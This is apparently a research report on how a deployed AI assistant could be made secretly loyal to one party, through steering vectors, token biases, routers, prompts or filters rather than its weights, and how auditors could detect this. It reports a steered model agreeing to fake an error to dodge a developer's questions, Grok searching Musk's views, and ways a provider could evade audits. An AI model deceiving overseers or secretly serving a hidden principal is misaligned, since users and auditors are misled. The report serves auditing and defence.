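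Anthropic stressed that it had used neither a system prompt nor fine-tuning. The demonstration was open, since users chose this version by clicking on a bridge logo. It would have failed as a covert loyalty within minutes, because the model mentioned the bridge in most answers, whether or not it was relevant.

### Shifting opinions

Later experiments changed a model's opinions less conspicuously. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using the difference between its activations on liberal and conservative texts. They then gave it a political questionnaire with 62 propositions, introduced with 11 different wordings. Steering in either political direction moved the answers as intended under all 11 wordings.

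Vectors made from English texts also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but sometimes made many more of them useless. When the vectors steered Turkish answers in the liberal direction at the strength used for the main English results, the average number of useless answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8. In English, it rose only from 0 to 1.4.

Steering a model towards a general preference could help a particular firm, although none of these studies steered a model to favour one company over a rival, and a political leaning is not loyalty to a party. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) steered models along dimensions such as budget against luxury, and found that within a moderate range the preference grew almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. If company A sells expensive hospital beds and company B sells cheap ones, steering a model towards luxury would help A without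 mentioning it.

Steering would not help A every time. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering moved models in the intended direction on average, but had the opposite effect on 29% to 43% of individual test items. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes such failures to behaviours that a single direction can't represent well. An unreliable vector could still bias the ministry's decisions over hundreds of bids, and the average result of a name swap could expose it.

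Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on the same Llama model, and their results suggest what steering is good for. The scores, out of 100, measure how strongly the model displayed each kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
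| Imitating a public figure | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked well for general dispositions but badly where the model had to draw on specific knowledge. This suggests that steering could make an assistant more trusting of suppliers' promises, but would be a poor way to make the assistant work out what firm A needs.

### Side effects

Steering also has unintended effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Steering one behaviour measurably changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Most commonly, answers became more elaborate or more terse.

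In an example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a Llama model was asked whether it would fake an error to avoid a developer's questions. It declined in formal language without steering, but agreed and joked about being perfect when steered. A sudden change in tone or length could therefore be a clue to steering, although an ordinary software update could also cause one.

Steering may become harder as models grow. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that larger models had a narrower range of usable steering strengths in a small test that tried to push models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Steering still has some use in the largest models. In tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers steered Mythos 5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated or graded.

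### Steering in real products

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to steering in a commercial service. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes an extension to the vLLM serving program that can switch steering on or off for each request with negligible slowdown. The extension also supports steering with a trigger. One method checks the activations at layer 12 for a particular pattern and, if it finds the pattern, adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 that promotes refusal. The commercial uses the paper cites mostly read activations to detect misuse, without changing them.

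The closest known case of hidden steering in a product is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop frontier language models "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The last of these includes adapters. Users would not be able to see when this happened. The quoted wording doesn't specify how much Anthropic would rely on steering.

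Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the passage was one paragraph in a 319-page document and that researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. By 11 June the system card instead described a switch to an older Claude model, with a notice to people using Anthropic's apps.

Anthropic expected the hidden version to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Someone who sent 1,000 requests typical of that traffic would have had only a 26% chance of triggering it even once:

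```
1 − (1 − 0.0003)^1,000 ≈ 26%
```

The restriction was deliberate and may have benefited Anthropic, since its competitors would have received worse help. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers that might lack adequate safeguards. It had published the policy, so this was not a covert loyalty, but a user who had not read the policy could have mistaken a weakened answer for the best answer the model could give.

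Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the same machinery could make an impartial model favour a company or government, perhaps only for one demographic group or one person. But there is no publicly documented case of a deployed product using steering or altered token scores to serve a hidden principal.

### Adding to a token's score

Logit manipulation happens later, after the model has scored every possible next token. The decoding code adds a number b, called a bias, to the score of a chosen token before the scores become probabilities. Take the earlier example in which "A" and "B" are equally likely to follow "The better bid is". If both have the score z and the code adds b = 1 to the score for "A", at a temperature of 1, then

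```
P(A) = e^(z + 1) / (e^(z + 1) + e^z)
     = e / (e + 1)
     = 2.718 / 3.718  ≈ 73%

P(B) ≈ 27%
```

The bias multiplies the odds of "A" by e^b, whatever they were before, so its effect depends on how certain the model already was.

| Chance of "A" without the bias | With b = 1 | With b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

A small bias towards "A" can settle a close decision between A and B that depends on one word. The model continues from whatever token the system picks, so it may then write several paragraphs justifying A. But if the model has already written an analysis that clearly favours B, the chance of "A" may be only 1%, and a bias of 1 hardly matters.

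A larger bias causes a different problem. In most positions, the name A doesn't belong and might have a 0.01% chance of appearing. With b = 5, that chance rises to 1.5%, so a 300-token answer would contain the name about four times where it made no sense.

The bias also applies regardless of meaning. "A delivered late" begins with the same token as "A delivered on time", so a boost to the name can produce more criticism of A as well as more praise. A fixed bias can't make the model soften a warning or question B's warranty. The code could recalculate the bias at every step using a second model that judges which words would help A, but an auditor would then have to examine the second model too.

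### Watermarks change token choices at scale

Google already alters how a chatbot picks its words to watermark its text, a purpose unrelated to loyalty. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes the method, SynthID-Text, which gives text a statistical pattern that software can later detect. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a random score for each candidate token. The system draws several candidates from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament, in which the higher score wins each match.

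A live test covered about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. These ratings are a crude measure, but a separate side-by-side comparison of answers to 3,000 questions also found no significant difference in quality. Google then used the watermark in Gemini.

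Google DeepMind (2024) had announced the text watermark publicly and said that the technology was meant to help prevent misuse of AI-generated content. The test is good evidence that a provider can alter token choices for a huge number of readers without a noticeable loss of quality. It is weaker evidence that a provider could favour A unnoticed, because Google's version is designed to leave the average probabilities unchanged. A tournament with a single match shows how. Suppose "A" and "B" are equally likely and each gets a random score of 0 or 1:

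| Random scores | How often | Chance that "A" wins |
|---|---|---|
| A higher | 25% | 75% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| B higher | 25% | 25% |
| Average | | 50% |

In one sentence the watermark may favour "A" as strongly as a bias of 1.1 would, but across many sentences it favours "B" as often as "A". A loyalty would have to shift the average, which a name swap measures.

### Compared with a line in the system prompt

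For most kinds of favouritism, a sentence in the system prompt is cheaper and more flexible than either method.

| | Prompt line | Steering vector | Token bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The prompt | The running model | The decoding settings or code |
| Preparation | Writing a sentence | Choosing a direction, layer and strength | Choosing tokens and a number |
| What it can express | Detailed instructions with conditions | A general tendency | More or less of certain words |
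| Where a reviewer would find it | The saved context | The serving code and its files | The decoding settings or code |

Steering is becoming easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that steering with a model's own neurons, which needs no extra training, works about as well as steering with trained vectors. Someone still has to test how strongly to steer and check for side effects, whereas the contractor could take a minute to add a line to the prompt telling the model to prefer older firms. Steering, however, adds no hidden instruction that a user could get the model to repeat.

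### What can be checked

Reviewers can read the inference code, the part of the serving stack that runs the model, for anything that changes activations or token scores. The contractor should also declare all token biases and watermarks, and every steering vector, including its strength, its layers and any condition that switches it on. The log should record which of these were active for each bid comparison. Blum and colleagues' system already registers its steering programs and tracks which ones apply to each request.

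Nobody can read a firm's name in a vector, so the auditor has to run the name swap with the vector off and then on, at the strength the ministry's assistant uses. The test should include full written answers, because Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing.

Undeclared changes are harder to find, but an auditor can look for them by recomputing outputs from the declared weights, context and settings. If the service also supplies its token probabilities, the auditor can compare the odds:

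```
shift = ln( served P(A) / served P(B) ) − ln( expected P(A) / expected P(B) )

served 73% and 27%, expected 50% and 50%:   shift ≈ 1.0
```

At a temperature of 1, a fixed token bias produces the same shift for every bid, while the shift from steering usually varies with the text. Harmless rounding on different hardware can also cause small differences, so the auditor should look for a shift that consistently favours A.

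## Does every user get the same model?

Many products use several models, so an auditor who wants to recompute an answer first has to know which one produced it. Two officials at the ministry could type the same question into the same app and get answers from different models, with nothing on the screen to show it.

### How a product chooses a model

The router, which picks the model variant for each request, can be a fixed rule, such as one that moves everyone to a smaller model when the servers are busy. It can also be a trained classifier that estimates how difficult or sensitive a request is.

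```
v       =  route( request, account, region, load )
answer  ~  P( y | context ; W_v )
```

Here v is the chosen variant and W_v denotes its weights. Two variants can also share the same weights and differ only in their adapter, system prompt or filters.

Companies have ordinary reasons to run several variants of a model at once. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, as Google did when it tested its watermark on Gemini. In a staged release, some customers get a new model before others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), individual users began getting GPT-5 on 7 August, a week before large organisations and universities. Users can also personalise a product, for example by choosing one of the four optional personalities that came with GPT-5.

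The model can also depend on the customer's plan. According to OpenAI's 2026 release notes, Go subscribers get a smaller voice model than subscribers to the more expensive Plus plan. A regional version may follow local law or run in local data centres. Some governments get their own versions, such as the Claude Gov models Anthropic announced for American national security agencies in June 2025.

### The GPT-5 router

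In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was one name for several models. A fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model worked through harder ones at length. A router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over. OpenAI kept training the router on which answers people preferred, how often the answers were correct, and when users switched models themselves. The company explained all this on launch day.

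The router broke that same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 8 August that it had been out of service for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). Anyone who tried GPT-5 during the fault could easily have blamed the model instead of the router. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, in a post quoted by Willison (2025).

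The router raised the share of free users using reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%, according to Altman's figures, reported by The Decoder. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped the automatic switching to reasoning models for free and Go users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. After that, the same hard question could reach a reasoning model automatically from a Plus account but not from a free one.

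OpenAI disclosed the change in its release notes of 11 December. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* describes it as a cost-saving measure, while OpenAI said free users preferred the standard chat experience. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves a hidden principal.

### Sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently.

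Later that month, after strong reactions from users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the company had begun testing this system. He said that it switched models one message at a time, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI had announced the policy in advance, but users had to ask to find out about a particular switch. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o and had not read the announcement would have had little reason to ask. The December change also ended this safety routing for free users. OpenAI said this was because its new default model did better on safety tests.

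### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and released Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June 2026 with additional safeguards. An audit of the weights would give the same result for both, even though they respond differently to some requests.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers would switch users to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and for attempts to copy Fable 5 by training on its answers. It said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that it would tell users about every switch. The exception was its limits on frontier language-model work, which it initially hid but soon made visible.

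What users are told about a switch depends on how they reach the model. Anthropic's apps show when a switch has happened and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to the Anthropic system card, the API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although a developer can set up a switch to another model. If the ministry's contractor set up a switch, the API's response would record it, but the official would see that record only if the contractor's app displayed it.

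Text that the user didn't write can also trigger a switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memories. If B's bid describes toxicology tests on its mattress coating and A's doesn't, Fable 5 might assess A's bid while an Opus model assesses B's.

Anthropic has changed the rules since launch. On 6 August it updated the biology classifier in its own apps and API, and customers using Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud were to get the update later. Anthropic also acknowledged that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The same request could therefore get a different model depending on when it was sent and through which service.

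### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score, which ranked second, belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and not released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena later added the released version, which ranked around 32nd.

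This case shows that a test result may come from a different model from the one people receive. Anyone who downloaded Maverick and examined its weights was not examining the model that the voters had liked. This wasn't a covert loyalty, because although Meta had an interest in a high score, there was no sign that the experimental version favoured anyone in its answers.

### What routing adds to the problem

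A router can favour a firm even if every model behind it is impartial. Suppose the ministry's assistant reviews each bid separately and, to save money, sends documents under 20 pages to a fast model and longer ones to a reasoning model. The numbers below are invented.

| | Firm A's bid | Firm B's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 pages | 60 pages |
| Model that reads it | Fast | Reasoning |
| Problems in the bid | 5 | 5 |
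| Problems found | 1 | 4 |

A looks better because a less careful model read its bid. Testing each model alone would reveal no preference for A. Swapping the names on the bids and testing the whole product wouldn't reveal one either, because the short bid would still go to the fast model under B's name. To find the cause, the auditor has to know which model read each bid.

Routing by account is harder to detect. A service could give a loyal variant only to the officials of one ministry and an impartial one to everyone else. If the ministry had 500 officials among a million users, a random sample of 1,000 users would on average include fewer than one of them. None of the companies above is known to have done this.

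Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 illustrate how averages can conceal such an effect. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison, the affected 0.03% of traffic would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same number of requests and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, the share within that small group would be

```
0.03% / 0.1% = 30%
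```

An effect that is barely noticeable across the whole service could be routine for a few customers, though this is only an illustration because real organisations differ greatly in size.

The auditor might also get a different variant from the one the officials use. This could happen by accident, because the test account is on another plan or in the other half of an A/B test, or it could be deliberate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send them to the genuine model. A clean audit would then apply only to the variant the auditor received, not to the one the ministry uses.

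### How often does an API serve a different model?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises one model but answers with another, intentionally or not. The replacement might be a smaller model, a model from another family or a fine-tuned version of the advertised one. Several studies have checked companies' model APIs for such substitutions or other unannounced changes.

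Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the Llama models that services offered with the weights Meta had released. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compared each endpoint with its own earlier behaviour, every hour for more than four months. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in places where the official API is unavailable.

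| Study | Endpoints tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 | 11 (35%) gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's weights |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | 189 | 29 (15%) had at least one suspected change |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, at three shadow APIs | 11 (46%) did not match the advertised model, and 3 more differed substantially from it |

The percentages measure different things. Compressing, watermarking or fine-tuning a model can change what it writes, so a different distribution of answers doesn't show that a provider swapped the model. A suspected change may also be an ordinary update. When asked about suspected changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

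The shadow APIs give the strongest evidence of substitution. At two of the three services, the endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. Another service's GPT-4o mini resembled a small Qwen model. Such replacements would save the reseller money. In a controlled trial, the identification method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so such errors would account for about one of the 24.

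Saving money doesn't easily explain four of the 11 mismatches, though, because the endpoint resembled a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash did match the advertised model, yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause, and they don't claim that any operator intended to deceive. Their results cover three unofficial resellers and are weak evidence about the official services.

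Even an honest provider's answers can look wrong to an auditor. Providers choose their own temperature, may discourage repeated words, and sometimes add a system prompt. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that the same nominal model can reach customers through different infrastructure and protocols. A busy provider may also use a compressed copy of the model to answer more people with the same machines.

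Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this variation in *API-TAIL* with a test that needs only the text of 200 answers and less than $0.16 in API charges. They collected answers from 26 endpoints that they assumed were honest, so their study doesn't measure how common substitution is. The test wrongly flagged each honest endpoint in at most 7% of simulated audits. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of replacement model and request settings.

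Two of their results are less encouraging. An endpoint whose provider openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. When one deployment of the previous Qwen release replaced the current one, the test with longer answers detected the change at most 7% of the time, even when the old model produced a quarter of the answers. A loyal version of the same model that changed only a few bid comparisons would probably be even harder to detect.

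### What can be checked

The auditor should read the routing rules and find out which details of the account they use. A rule that mentions the ministry, an official's role or one of the bidders needs an explanation, though a separate government version might provide an innocent one. A trained router has no such list to read. For that kind of router, the contractor should save every version, and the auditor can send it matched requests:

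```
difference = P( variant v | request, ministry account )
           − P( variant v | same request, ordinary account )
```

The auditor should repeat the test for each variant, with enough accounts to average out the effects of random A/B tests. Using real officials' accounts, with their permission, avoids the risk that the service treats test accounts differently.

An auditor could use a register of live variants to decide what to test. For each variant, the register should list the hashes of the weights and any adapter, the system prompt, the filters, the dates of use and the users who can receive it. The auditor should test every variant that an official might get, including one served to only 1% of users in an experiment.

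The log should then record which variant wrote each answer and why the router chose it. Fable 5's labels already provide part of this. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Hacker News post, a programmer says he checked the logs of OpenAI's coding agent after it became slower and found GPT-5.2 named as the model. This is one user's report and doesn't establish the cause, but a record attached to the answer made the switch visible. If a variant appears in the ministry's log but not in the register, the contractor should explain why.

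As with adapters, a name alone isn't enough, and a dishonest provider could falsify it.

The ministry could reduce the problem by requiring one dated version of the model for all its bid comparisons and keeping its accounts out of experiments. The contractor would then have to ask before moving to a newer version. This would be less convenient for the ministry because a request that a safety classifier blocked would stop instead of going to another model. When awarding a contract, the official could wait for a person to look at the bid.

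## Why does auditing only the weights leave the other places open?

An auditor could correctly find no loyalty in a model's weights, and the ministry's assistant could still favour firm A. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The answer an official reads depends on every part of the system.
2. Parts outside the weights can produce favouritism by themselves.
3. Those parts can change after an audit, quickly and through the work of a few people.
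4. A weights-only audit gives no information about them.

If parts of the system other than the weights can produce favouritism, and the audit gives no information about them, a clean result can't show that the assistant is impartial. According to the third premise, even an audit of the whole system goes out of date. All four claims are broadly right, but each needs some qualification.

### One model name, two sets of answers

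*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that answers depend on more than the weights. The researchers used both APIs and the web apps that most people use to ask models from four companies to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and ended with an unsupported claim that mixing between populations is harmful.

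| Model and date | Average score by API | Average score on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4, 8 to 11 November 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, 23 to 24 November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, 14 to 15 February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |

In the first test, Grok 4's web scores ranged from 10 to 92. Within two weeks they had settled close to 71, while the API average stayed the same. On 7 November, between the two tests, Elon Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. xAI published no documentation of a change. An auditor who tested Grok 4 only through the API would have missed the change in the web scores.

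The average of 5.5 in the last row is misleading. Thirteen of the 15 web answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42, which looks more like a malfunction than a low opinion of the claim.

Other companies' models also responded differently through the API and on the web. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web in November, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web in February. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a score in all 15 web attempts but answered 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.2 scored about 20 both ways, so the parts around a model don't always make a visible difference. All the models correctly rated two control statements, one well established and one long rejected, so general ignorance of biology can't explain the gaps.

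The study covers one topic, with few web runs for each model, and Scarso and colleagues don't know what caused the changes. They set the temperature to 0 for the API tests, which users of the web apps can't do, so some of the variation in the web scores may be chance. The web app may also have switched models in November, since its new average of 71 is close to the 70 that a different model, Grok 4 Fast, scored by API later that month. In that case the weights behind the app did change, but an audit of Grok 4's weights would not have covered the new ones. None of this is evidence of a covert loyalty, because it isn't obvious whose interests a generous score for a bad theory would serve.

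### Favouritism from a prompt alone

To test whether something outside the weights can produce favouritism, researchers have to keep the models the same and change only that thing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, did this with 2,012 people who each chose an e-book, most of them with help from a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so no model could have learned to prefer them in training.

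| Chatbot's task | People who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| List sponsored books first, describe all neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuade, and hide the intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The accuracy figure is the share of books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

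People chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the models were instructed to persuade them, even though the models had to work out how. Adding caveats about the other books predicted success better than praising the sponsored ones. In the ministry's app, the equivalent would be dwelling on the gaps in B's warranty. An official comparing written bids may be harder to sway than someone choosing an e-book, because the official has more at stake.

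The prompt relied on the models' skill at persuasion, but every capable assistant has that skill, and an auditor looking for a loyalty would have no reason to report it. A filter that deletes criticism of A, or code that never fetches complaints about A, would work even if the model lacked that skill.

### How fast, and by whose hands?

The table compares the places where a loyalty could sit. The entries on breadth are judgements from the published experiments and cases.

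| Location | Who can write to it | Who can read it | How fast it changes | Whom it reaches | How broad a behaviour it supports | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web authors, developer's staff | Developer, or anyone if the data are open | Months, with the next model | All users of the model | A preference or a fixed response | Documents in the corpus |
| Fine-tuned weights | Whoever trains the model or can replace its file | Holders of the file, but not as plain text | Hours to weeks, or minutes for a swap | All users of that version | Potentially very broad | Training records, changed hash |
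| Adapter | Whoever trains it or can load it | Holders of the file, but not as plain text | Minutes to hours | One customer or many | Potentially broad | Separate file unless merged, changed hash |
| System prompt and chat template | Developer, operator, redistributor of the model | The same people, and users if it leaks | Minutes | All users of the product | Broad while the text is in the context | Edit history, saved context |
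| Retrieval corpus and ranking | Operator, search engine, authors of documents | Operator, and the public in part | Minutes to days | People who ask about the subject | One-sided information, or instructions | Saved passages and their scores |
| Tool definitions and instruction files | Tool owners, add-on authors, colleagues | Operator, and users who open the files | Minutes | Users of that tool or project | Broad if the model obeys them | Saved context |
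| Memory | The agent, from whatever it reads | Operator, and users if the product allows it | Any session | Usually one user | False facts or standing preferences | Stored notes |
| Scaffold code | Operator's programmers, package authors | The same people | Minutes to days | All users of the agent | Choosing what the model reads | Code history, log of tool calls |
| Rewriting layer | Operator or developer | The same people | Minutes | All users | Broad if a model does the rewriting | Gap between text typed and text received |
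| Output filter | Operator or developer | The same people | Minutes | All users, or one region | Deleting or replacing answers | Gap between text written and text seen |
| Steering and token scores | Whoever runs the model | The same people | Minutes, and can vary by request | All users or chosen requests | General tendencies or favoured words | Serving code, shifted probabilities |
| Router | Whoever runs the service | The same people | Minutes, and can vary with load | Chosen accounts or requests | As broad as the variants behind it | Name of the variant in the log |

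The premise about speed applies best to the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues report that Anthropic's published prompts for Claude at first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, but within months ruled out graphic sexual or violent writing.

Access to the places outside the weights varies. Some companies require several reviewers for a prompt edit, while anyone with a website can add to what a search tool finds. The weights can also be changed quickly, since an attacker could swap in a poisoned model, as Banerjee and Aarne warn. A hash check would detect the swap, but there is no equally settled practice for checking a whole product whose documents and routing change throughout the day.

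### What a clean result leaves unknown

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the weights contain a loyalty to A and, independently, a 3% chance that some other part does. An audit of the weights detects 90% of the loyalties in them and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probabilities become:

```
loyalty somewhere, before the audit:   1 − 0.98 × 0.97        ≈ 4.9%
loyalty in the weights, after it:      0.002 / (0.002 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%
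loyalty somewhere, after it:           1 − 0.998 × 0.97       ≈ 3.2%
```

Auditing only the weights removes most of the risk there but none of the risk elsewhere, so even a perfect audit would leave 3%. The remaining risk could also grow, since someone who learns that the auditors examine only the weights has a reason to put the loyalty in the prompt instead.

Auditing the weights can still provide a little information about the risk from the prompt. If one team controls both, clean weights are weak evidence that the team is honest. The auditor can also give the model a range of slanted prompts and measure how readily it obeys. This helps estimate how much harm a bad prompt could do, but it can't establish whether the contractor has written one.

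### Where was Grok 4's interest in Musk's opinions?

The best-known case of a model deferring to its owner doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, Willison (2025) described in *Grok* asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Its visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer referred to Musk's views. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that Grok also looked for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

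Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither contained an instruction to look up Musk, which would have been the obvious explanation for why Grok did so. The system prompt called for sources representing all sides.

The system prompt did, however, identify the model as "Grok 4 built by xAI". Willison guessed that the model combined this with what it had learned about who owns xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, saying that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

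One way to locate a tendency is to change one part at a time and see whether it disappears. Changing the question had a large effect. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments on both sides. Without the search tool, Grok could not have looked up Musk's latest posts. xAI changed the prompt, adding the line against relying on Musk's stated beliefs.

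The tendency to side with the company was probably in the weights, because nothing in the known instructions asked for it. xAI nevertheless changed the prompt first, and an interim version quoted by The Decoder said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The tendency led to searches for Musk's posts only when the model had a search tool and was asked for its own opinion. An auditor who tested the weights without a search tool would therefore have missed the searches, and reading the prompt alone would have shown only a sensible request for balance.

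A single test could also have missed it. In one run that Willison describes, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine".

### Can only the weights hold a strategic loyalty?

Favouring a company is easier than pursuing its interests strategically. One could therefore object that a prompt or filter might tilt a few bid comparisons, but only trained weights could make an assistant act as A's agent.

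This is right about filters, token biases and routers, which select or adjust what models write and can't plan anything. It is much less convincing about prompts. The chatbots in the e-book experiment had no prior attachment to the sponsored books, yet they tailored their arguments to each customer, using judgement already in the weights to pursue a goal set by the prompt. Banerjee and Aarne similarly argue that, in training attacks, a sophisticated loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in the model's capability, not the method of attack. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore achieve more as models become more capable.

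A loyalty in the weights lasts longer and reaches more users than one placed elsewhere. This would matter to a state that wanted to influence every user of a model, or to anyone who wanted the model to tamper with its successors. Firm A doesn't need that permanence or reach, because it only needs to win the contract for hospital beds.

### Does somebody soon notice plain text?

In a 2025 post on secretly loyal AIs, Banerjee rates the plausibility of different routes to a loyalty and gives a plain-text instruction a low rating. The ratings are for a case where someone wants to subvert a leading AI developer's own models. Banerjee says in a footnote that they are "based on vibes", so they are best read as one researcher's informed guesses.

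| Route | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction in the developer's system prompt | Low |
| Coded instruction in that prompt | High |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Low |
| Fine-tuning that ties a behaviour to a trigger | Medium |
| Subliminal learning | Medium |
| Feedback from human raters | Low |
| Feedback from an AI judge that follows written principles | High |
| Training on tasks with automatically checked answers | Low |
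| Parts around the model, such as retrieval and tools | Medium |
| AI agents that research new methods | Very high |

Banerjee gives practical reasons for the low rating of plain text. The culprit would have to put the instruction into the prompt of every system they wanted to control, keep most colleagues from reading it, and stop users from getting the model to repeat it. The Grok instruction about Musk and Trump supports this view, since a user exposed it within a week of the model's release.

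Far fewer people read a small product's prompt. Perhaps two people at the contractor ever open the ministry's prompt, and no official has a reason to ask for it. Even public text can go unnoticed, as WhatsApp's hidden notes did until a company happened to look at the code. People also can't reliably infer the instruction from the answers, as the 9.5% accuracy in the e-book experiment shows. Someone who reads the prompt may still not recognise the purpose of "prefer the supplier with more years in the market", because it sounds like ordinary procurement advice.

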